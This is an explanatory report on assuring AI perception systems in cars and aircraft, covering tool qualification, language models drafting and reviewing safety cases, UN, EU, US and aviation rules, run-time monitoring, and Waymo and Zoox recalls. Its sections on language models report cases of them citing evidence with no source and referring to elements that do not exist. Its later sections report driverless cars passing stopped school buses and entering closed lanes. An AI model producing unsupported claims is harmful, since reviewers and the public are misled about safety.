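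*Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) says test software should be qualified because an undetected failure in the tool can mask errors in the system. The aviation scheme still ranks the script that counts misses low, at TQL-4 or TQL-5, because it can't add an error to the aircraft. That ranking makes sense for conventional software, where reviews and other tests may catch a fault the script hides. For a neural network, the count of misses is often the main check on the labels, the framework and the conversion to run on the car's computer, so a fault in the script can hide a fault in any of them.

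A short script is easy to qualify. An engineer can take 100 encounters in which the detector found the sign, delete its output for them and check that the script reports exactly 100 more misses. Someone else can write a second version from the requirement alone and compare the results. The script should also read its pass mark from the requirement, which would have prevented the confusion between 1% and 3% in SMIRK.

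### Language models that draft safety cases

The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Developers would like large language models to do some of this writing. With *SmartGSN* (2024), for example, a user supplies an argument pattern and facts about the system, and one of two GPT-4 models uses the facts to fill in the pattern.

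Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, tried this approach on the part of Apollo that predicts the movements of other road users. They wrote a safety case with 38 elements by hand, then had GPT-4o recreate it five times with their engineering documents and five times without. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, these were the averages:

| Input | Exact match | Similarity of meaning |
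|---|---|---|
| Pattern, rules, worked example and system documents | 0.386 | 0.82 |
| A short request with none of these | 0.014 | 0.212 |

The model did much better with the documents, but people had already done the hazard analysis and derived the requirements those documents contain. The scores also measure resemblance to the handwritten case, which may be wrong, so a model could match it perfectly and reproduce its gaps. Odu and colleagues assumed that nobody had observed erroneous behaviour in the component, and Baidu's engineers had not reviewed the argument.

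Evidence links are easier to check. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, built a system in which a language model searches a company's files repeatedly before it writes. It produced 70 cybersecurity arguments for a wildfire monitor. The arguments cited 356 pieces of evidence, of which 49 (about 14%) had no link to a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues regard these as useful signs of missing documentation. They could also be evidence the model invented, or documents its search failed to find, and a person has to determine which.

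The measure checks only whether a link exists, so some of the other 86% may be wrong. The researchers also trained a separate program to judge whether one statement supports another, and report an accuracy of 88%. They tested it on only 24 pairs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 97%.

### Language models that review them

Yu and colleagues had four language models review four safety and security cases against four criteria, which produced 960 reviews. The models gave similar average marks but agreed on individual marks about as often as they would by chance. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

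Some of the reviews were useful. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that a medical pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim to prevent overdoses. But all four models sometimes referred to elements that didn't exist or failed to list every duplicated label. An ordinary program can find duplicates without error, so there is little reason to use a language model for this. Newer models may review better, but someone would have to test them on real safety cases to find out.

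The quality of defeaters written by language models is difficult to measure because experts disagree about it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two specialists' ratings of such defeaters. For a cruise control system, one specialist gave full marks to the reasoning in 55 of 75 defeaters and the other in 50. They gave the same mark in only 42 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict. Two studies could therefore report similar error rates for a model but classify different outputs as wrong.

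Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the ratings the specialists agreed on. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, so it can imitate many of those ratings, but a developer can't use this result to determine who was right in the disputed cases.

Replacing the human judge with another language model can make the evaluation less reliable. Ikhwantri and colleagues compared two programs that check arguments. In one setting, the product's owner agreed with the better program in 50% of cases and with the weaker one in 17%. A language model judge agreed with them in 11% and 39% of cases, respectively, so it would have picked the weaker program. The owner was also one of the researchers, which makes his ratings less independent, but the reversal is large.

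### The dispute over using them

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked at the case for such tools after the US aviation regulator suggested that similar software could generate certification documents. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well the models performed, and concluded that none had shown that the idea works.

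They object that a model may have seen the published examples during training, so recreating them shows little about its ability to handle a new system. The examples are also much smaller than a real safety case. Their more fundamental objection is that thinking about how the system could fail takes the most effort. A fluent draft saves typing but may tempt engineers to skip that thinking, and nobody knows how well people check such drafts.

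Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, replies that language models can draft these documents if developers restrict them to sources that people can verify. The wildfire study tested such a system, and one in seven pieces of evidence still lacked a source. Restricting the sources does make the output easier to check than text a model writes from memory, but it doesn't answer the objection about supervision, because a genuine test report can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

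*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that generated safety cases can be hard to distinguish from human-written ones. Readers may therefore not know which kind they are supervising. A developer should record which parts a model wrote and who checked them.

The reasoning behind tool qualification suggests that a language model is least risky when reviewers draw up their own list of defeaters before asking it for more. A poor answer then wastes some of their time. If they ask the model instead of searching themselves, its answer may omit a defeater, such as the lack of roadworks on the test routes, and later steps might not reveal the omission. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with a checklist of common defeaters, which would cost less and always contain the same questions.

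## What approval requires on the road and in the air

A developer may have to submit its finished safety case to an authority before selling any vehicles, or may only have to keep it on file. This depends on the country, whether the product is a road vehicle or an aircraft, and the legal standing of the documents that apply. A law is binding, while a standard is an agreed method that developers follow voluntarily unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Guidance explains what evidence an authority is likely to accept.

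### Five voluntary documents for cars

Carmakers can build their evidence around five documents, none of which is a law in itself. The last column shows how each applies to the stop-sign car.

| Document | Subject | Question about the stop-sign car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | What happens if a memory error corrupts the network's weights? |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | How often does the detector miss faded signs when nothing has broken? |
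| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Do the training images include enough faded signs? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of a complete automated driving system | Does the car as a whole, including its fallback, cope with a missed sign? |
| UL 4600 | Content of the safety case | Does the argument deal with temporary signs at roadworks? |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, overlaps with both older standards because it covers inadequate outputs, design errors and random hardware faults in AI components. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and has already marked it for revision. It doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as automatic labellers, and leaves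 developers to decide how many pictures of faded signs are enough.

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address but lets the developer set the pass criteria. An assessor can use it to notice that a safety case omits roadworks, but not to decide whether missing 5 signs in 100,000 is acceptable.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving because its members approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law that also suits countries without type approval, such as the US.

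Neither text binds a carmaker yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. That can happen no earlier than the end of January 2027, so no carmaker can hold an approval under it as of December 2026.

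European authorities can already approve driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it covers automated valet parking and vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

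Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, sets out what a manufacturer has to provide:

- evidence of a safety management system, which covers how the company handles safety from development to service and includes independent audits
- a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk
- a description of the ODD, including roads, weather, lighting and other traffic
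- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulator is credible
- a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting safety-relevant events, supported by a data recorder in each vehicle

Under type approval, the safety case goes to the national approval authority, which can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Other participating countries then recognise the approval. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the British representative told Switzerland, in answer to its question, that the rules on an authority's competence apply only to the authority granting an approval, not to those receiving it. A car can therefore be driven in a country whose officials have never judged its safety case, so a lenient authority could affect safety well beyond its own territory.

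### What the UN text requires of perception

The draft global regulation requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. For a stop sign, which is clearly relevant, the clause gives no detection distance, permitted number of misses or confidence level. The 80 metres and the 5 misses in 100,000 encounters remain the developer's own figures, and the developer has to defend them to the authority.

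This wording comes from the January 2026 draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the later changes to Regulation No. 185, which were mostly editorial except for those on fallback and data recording. The duty to detect objects therefore probably did not change.

The system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", which is the closest thing to a pass mark. The text doesn't specify how often such a driver misses a stop sign. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues could provide a figure for visibility, but a carmaker would have to run them with road signs.

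It is also unclear what counts as relevant. The draft describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When one expert proposed in May to count animals as road users, others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs addresses a more pressing case by requiring the system to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents, such as the police hand signals in Waymo's recall.

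The official guidance on both texts is unfinished and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so applicants now have no agreed interpretation to work from. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. An authority that checks only the assessment section could overlook a requirement that the manufacturer hasn't met.

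The duty to detect objects also applies to end-to-end networks, but an authority can't inspect a list of detections if the network doesn't produce one. In October, Japan proposed that the UN experts first identify the issues with such networks, then discuss possible requirements, and then amend the text. The experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

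Reporting from the road will only partly make up for the missing numbers. The European Commission presented research on safety indicators that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. But this indicator would not register a car running a stop sign at an empty junction, because there is no vehicle ahead.

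### Self-certification in the US

In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. They don't have to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a safety case before selling a car, and no federal standard covers automated driving systems. Some states, such as California, require permits to operate driverless cars on public roads.

The global regulation doesn't change this automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country is expected either to start a national process to adopt all or part of such a text, or to give written notice of why it can't. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Instead, NHTSA opened a comment period, running from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027, for new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, testing and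 work zones. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand the agency's authority and replace the varying state rules with a federal framework.

### Learning assurance for aircraft

In both the US and Europe, aircraft need approval before they fly. For conventional airborne software, approval depends partly on traceability, which means engineers can link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that traceability fails for a trained network because training produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a function of the aircraft.

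EASA proposes learning assurance to fill the gap. The applicant writes requirements for the learned component and its ODD, then shows that the data are correct, complete and representative. For a runway detector, for example, the applicant would have to show that the images cover the whole landing cone. After training, the applicant verifies the network, converts it for the aircraft's computer and verifies it again there. The data and the learning process need their own checks because a network can score well on a test set that has the same faults as its training set.

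This process is part of Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance that the paper itself describes as not yet "definitive or detailed". EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist, so applicants have good reason to follow it. The paper illustrates its objectives with Daedalean's camera-based landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system, but applies the guidance to them only partially. EASA reports that a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two partners, already under way when the paper appeared, looked for concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

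Formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and the agency plans a second proposal that would apply them to individual areas of aviation. EASA has also released a draft Issue 03 of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be remote or absent. Applicants can use the draft to see where EASA is heading, but neither it nor the NPA is binding.

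The industry standard that should supply the working detail is late. SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish ED-324/ARP6983 in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE's working-group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. To apply it, applicants will probably need the supporting information and use cases, which are due in June 2027.

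*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, sponsored by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what to do when a function fails). It recommends further research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. It was published in June 2026, but the research behind it ended in September 2024. It is a research report and places no duties on applicants.

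### Why aviation begins by assisting the pilot

The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also apply only up to design assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would have major but not catastrophic effects. If the hazard analysis leads to a stricter level, the applicant can't use the standard.

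Such a limit makes sense because testing can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Rules for large aircraft allow about one failure per 100,000 flight hours if the effects are major and one per billion if they are catastrophic. Demonstrating these rates with 95% confidence takes about three times as many hours without a failure, or 300,000 and 3 billion. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need one year for the major case and 10,000 years for the catastrophic one. For conventional software, regulators accept a rigorous development process instead of such a test, but experience doesn't yet show that a rigorous training process makes a network equally dependable.

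If a perception system gets the runway position wrong in clear weather, the pilot can see that the aircraft isn't lined up and ignore the system. In fog, when nobody can see the runway, the same error could destroy the aircraft. The first approved systems are therefore likely to help pilots who could land without them, which limits the systems' value but lets airlines collect evidence at low risk.

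This approach depends on the pilot noticing the error, and a pilot may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The first issue of the standard leaves out human factors, and EUROCAE's separate report on them is also still a draft. However, EASA's guidance covers how people and AI share tasks, so an applicant in Europe can't assume the pilot will catch every error.

Carmakers have a comparable starting point in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance and leaves the driver responsible. But road regulators have moved on to driverless operation sooner than aviation regulators, partly because a car can usually stop when its perception is uncertain, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

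### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through the laws that already govern them. It amends those laws so that the European Commission, when writing new rules on AI safety components, must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A carmaker therefore deals with the vehicle approval authority and doesn't need separate approval under the Act for its stop-sign detector.

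Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The agency wants the resulting framework to also be usable in areas of aviation that the article does not name.

### Machinery and ships

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and change their behaviour as they learn, such as a person detector that stops a robot. At sea, the international collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", which is hard to translate into a score for a camera. These rules also apply to warships, but navies generally approve their own vessels, so a supplier of naval perception systems has to agree the safety evidence with the navy concerned.

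### One requirement compared: run-time monitoring

The regimes differ more clearly when applied to a single safeguard. This table shows what each requires or recommends when a system is no longer fit to continue:

| Regime | What the system has to recognise | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (voluntary) | Faults in the electronics | A safe state, reached before the fault can cause harm |
| UN texts (not yet binding on carmakers) | Faults, collisions, leaving the ODD, a driver who doesn't take over | A stop that reduces the risk |
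| Chinese standard (from July 2027) | For cars with a fallback driver, a failure to take over | A minimum-risk manoeuvre, with the ability to change lanes |
| US federal road rules | Nothing specific to automated driving | Nothing specific to automated driving |
| EASA (guidance) | Problems with the input, the output or the internal representation | A response based on the aircraft's safety assessment |
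| FAA-sponsored report (research) | Not specified | Further research on monitoring |

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes a proposed clarification that the UN texts require every automated system to aim to stop in a safe location after leaving its ODD, whether or not a person is available to take over. British officials still listed open questions in September, including how to assess the risk of such a stop and which obligations apply after it.

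In thick fog, these duties require the stop-sign car to recognise that it has left its ODD and to stop safely. They apply less clearly to a faded sign in clear weather, because the car is inside its ODD, nothing has broken and no driver has failed to respond. The car still has a general duty to detect relevant objects, but none of the stated triggers requires a monitor that would notice a missed sign. EASA's guidance comes closer to requiring one because it includes the network's own representation of the scene, but methods for monitoring that representation are still experimental.

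The UN texts also don't specify what share of errors a monitor must catch. The 95% in the stop-sign illustration comes from the developer's own allowance, and an authority could reasonably ask for the calculation behind it.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

The UN texts deliberately rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supports adopting the global text but objects to this approach as a basis for American law.

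The Alliance's best argument is that a fixed test gives the same result whoever performs it. A manufacturer can find out whether a car complies before selling it, and a regulator can buy the same model and repeat the test. With a safety case, the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgement, and the Alliance adds that an outside reviewer doesn't remove this subjectivity. It also complains that the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a company can't know when it has tested enough. The mix-up of limits in SMIRK's safety case shows that the worry about judgement is justified.

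The guidance may make this harder to resolve. In April, the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in tests of the fallback response, according to a draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The guidance would instead encourage manufacturers to justify the number and choice of scenarios. This would allow for different vehicles and ODDs, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

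The argument against relying on fixed tests is that any practical one is too small. Suppose a regulator requires 100 approaches to a stop sign without a miss. A detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000 passes nine times out of ten, although it misses 20 times as many signs as the stop-sign example allows. Developers who know the signs and track in advance can also tune the detector to those signs. A safety case can include 60,000 varied encounters, the monitor's performance and the limits of the ODD, none of which a day on a test track can cover.

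The Alliance asks for objective measures based on driving scenarios, but also argues that a measurable human benchmark is still a subject of research and that fixing one too early could create confusion. The tests that would replace the safety case therefore don't exist yet. The Alliance also considers the draft's rules on simulation too prescriptive, because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff.

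The Netherlands has proposed moving further towards regulating the manufacturer's organisation. Manufacturers would operate an AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes, so there would be no need for AI test procedures for each product or a new approval for each model update. That would save authorities a great deal of work, but a well-run company can still train a detector that misses signs, so evidence of safety would have to come more from results on the road.

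Fixed tests are more useful as a minimum alongside the safety case. A detector that misses one sign in 20 would fail the 100-approach test more than 99% of the time, but it could meet a requirement for detection in 95% of frames. A regulator could also standardise the evidence in the safety case without dictating the design, by requiring miss rates per encounter, a stated confidence level and signs chosen by someone outside the development team. China's representative told the UN experts that the country's national rules build on the global draft with additional and more specific provisions.

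## After approval: incidents, recalls and updates

Once the car is in service, its software and surroundings start to differ from those described in the safety case. Authorities will hear about crashes through mandatory reports, but the developer needs to notice sooner that a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

### An indicator for the stop-sign claim

After approval, engineers use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to monitor the safety case. Schubert and colleagues explain that each SPI belongs to a particular claim in the safety case and helps to assess whether the assumptions behind that claim still hold. The fleet's total mileage is not an SPI, because a change in mileage does not make any claim false.

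In the stop-sign argument, the tracker may fail to confirm a sign by the 52-metre mark in at most 5 of 100,000 encounters. The car can't count these failures itself, but the developer can find many of them afterwards. Every night, a program compares the cars' routes with a survey of stop signs and lists each approach where the tracker didn't confirm the sign by 52 metres. Staff then check the video, in case someone has removed the sign.

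Suppose 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day and meet two signs a mile. They have 140,000 encounters a week, in which the claim allows seven failures. The developer could decide to reopen the claim whenever a week brings eight or more:

| True failures per 100,000 encounters | Expected failures per week | Chance of eight or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 5 | 7 | 40% |
| 10 | 14 | 97% |

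A detector twice as good as required would set off a needless review about once every 37 weeks. If an update made it twice as bad as allowed, the developer would almost certainly know within a week. Smaller declines take longer to show up, so the developer also needs a running total over several months.

A reopened claim does not count as supported until the developer has new evidence, and someone must decide whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime. The developer should set the threshold in advance, as with a test plan.

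The survey doesn't list temporary signs at roadworks. When a car confirms a sign that isn't in the survey, the program can look for other cars that recently passed the same spot without reporting it. This method can't find signs that no car detects.

Other claims need different indicators. The developer can track the share of encounters in rain to check the claim that the test encounters resemble those in service. A single confirmed failure should be enough to reopen the claim that the car slows down or stops when it leaves its ODD.

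### Finding the claim that failed

After an incident, the developer first has to decide whether other cars could repeat it the same day, since the whole fleet runs much the same software. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company had reviewed 13 such entries on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The developer therefore has to restrict the fleet within hours, usually before anyone knows the cause.

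Engineers can then follow the recording from the sensors to the brakes and look for the first step that went wrong. In a collision on 8 May, described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer directing traffic had waved a Waymo car to a stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward and hit another vehicle. The car had obeyed the signal at first, so training the network on more pictures of hand signals would probably not have helped. The collision disproved the claim that the car remembers an instruction while it can't see the person who gave it. The car needs the same ability when a parked truck blocks its view of a stop sign.

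### Software updates and new territory

Replaying recorded encounters tests an updated detector, but an update can also cause trouble in a function that nobody has changed.

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software then sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature was not new, but this behaviour appeared only with the release, so re-verification has to cover every function that uses the output of the changed part. In the stop-sign car, for example, a new tracker that merges nearby objects could lose signs even if the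 detector's test score stays the same.

Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage from such surprises, but evidence then accumulates slowly. Ten of the 100 cars would take 30 days to complete 60,000 encounters. Waymo moved faster because its cars were already breaking the law. It decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

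Waymo's correction may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known violations happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. The inquiry still has to establish whether the original fault remains or the later violations have another cause.

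Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are issued only for violations that somebody saw and reported, and cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer. A better indicator would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car moved off too early, calculated separately for each software version.

A change of ODD can invalidate a claim without any change to the software. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a Waymo expansion that included San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then revised its passenger safety plan and submitted it to another state agency for approval. The stop-sign argument would need revising too. Suppose temporary signs make up one encounter in 500 in the first city and the detector misses one in 200 of them. That is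 one miss per 100,000 encounters. In a city where temporary signs make up one encounter in 100, the same detector would miss five per 100,000, which uses up the whole allowance.

### Recognition or decision-making

Companies write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. In the four reports below, the companies left the cause field blank, so readers have to infer the cause from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

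| Case | Recognition | Decision-making | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (June 2026) | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Cars near San Francisco may have given other hazards priority | Which of the two explains the entries near San Francisco |
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | No failure to see the bus | Cars drove on to avoid blocking it | Nothing about the original fault, but it predates most of the violations |
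| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | Car detected water that might be impassable | Car slowed but did not stop | How deep the system judged the water to be |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (July 2026) | Software may not detect smoke | Software may not respond to it | Whether the car saw the smoke late or misjudged it |

An ODD monitor would have helped little with the school buses, because they are a normal part of city traffic. A rule that keeps the car stationary until the stop arm retracts could have prevented the original fault, if it could override the planner.

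The flood case also shows the need for a rule about how a car responds to what it detects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied car that met a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. A monitor that required a stop whenever the lane ahead might be impassable would have helped, whereas a more sensitive water detector would not necessarily have done so.

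Waymo instead narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather limits and map changes. Such limits can keep cars away from roads that are likely to flood, but not from water that collects somewhere unexpected. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These entries show that the restriction didn't cover the whole problem, though they don't prove that it failed, because the recall concerned faster roads. NHTSA also reminded Waymo that it still had to submit a description of the final remedy.

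An ODD monitor on the car has a better chance with smoke. On 20 June an unoccupied Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". A weather service would not report the smoke from one fire, so the car has to measure visibility itself. It has to measure along the lane ahead, because the air around the car may be clear until it reaches the smoke.

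Zoox found no other event of this kind and updated the software on 15 July. Because only one such event is known, a few more weeks without another would be weak evidence that the update works, and tests with real or simulated smoke would be better. A week before the recall, the regulator's head had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

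The freeway entries in Phoenix would have been the easiest to prevent. Those construction zones were planned in advance, so a program could have checked the car's position against a list of closures without recognising any signs. Near San Francisco, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closed lane, and a monitor would have had to recognise the cones itself. If the main system had seen the cones but given another hazard priority, a separate rule could have stopped the car, but if it hadn't seen them, a monitor using the same detections would have missed them too.

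### A restriction the car has to recognise

Waymo's June remedy addressed both explanations. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, according to AutoSpies. Waymo narrowed the operating scope on 6 November, but its cars entered closed lanes three more times on 9 November.

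California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets and filed the recall of all 4,488 vehicles on 19 November.

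Waymo's statement on that recall, quoted by The Straits Times, describes "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. The statement doesn't make clear whether the fault lies in recognition or decision-making. But continuing to drive in the lane means that a second safeguard failed as well, because a car that has entered a closed lane by mistake should notice and leave it safely.

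Excluding closed lanes from the operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the car can detect that a lane is closed. If it misses the cones, it also fails to detect that it has left its ODD, so the fallback never starts.

A ban on all freeways avoids this because the car needs only a map and its own position to comply. The ban also rules out thousands of harmless trips, but the developer can verify that the car complies. A list of planned closures is a compromise between the two. It works until a road crew starts early or police close a lane after a crash, when the car still has to recognise cones, signs and people.

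Developers can apply the same test to any proposed restriction by asking which measurement the car would use to detect that the restriction applies. The car can use its speedometer to comply with a ban on driving above 50 km/h, but to comply with a ban on driving through roadworks, it would rely largely on the perception system whose weakness led to the restriction.

### Fewer crashes and a failed requirement

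Waymo answers its critics by saying that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Its latest published comparison, reported by Engadget in June 2026, shows 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, but other evidence is also favorable. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. Both can be true if mileage grew faster than accidents.

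A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous weakness. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same mileage, including one in a closed lane. If the fleet has eight, including four in closed lanes, it has 92% fewer serious crashes overall but four times as many in closed lanes, which is the relevant comparison for a crew repairing the road.

None of the 11 entries since October led to a collision, so they don't appear in the crash rate. But this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each had carried a 24% risk of a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance of 11 independent entries without one. Some of these cars may have entered the same closure, in which case the entries weren't independent and the evidence would be weaker still.

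A record built up mainly on city streets also shows little about freeways, where a mistake happens at higher speed.

Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Such a comparison helps in judging how urgent a fault is, but it can't show that the car meets its own requirement to stay behind the bus. Federal investigators are examining a collision in January in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Whatever they find, one crash among many millions of miles can't refute a claim about the cars' average safety.

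The company's argument is a reason not to take the whole fleet off the road. If its figures are right, passengers who went back to human drivers would face more serious crashes. California's restriction is consistent with this argument, intentionally or not, because it bars the cars from the roads where a specific claim has failed and still allows them on city streets.
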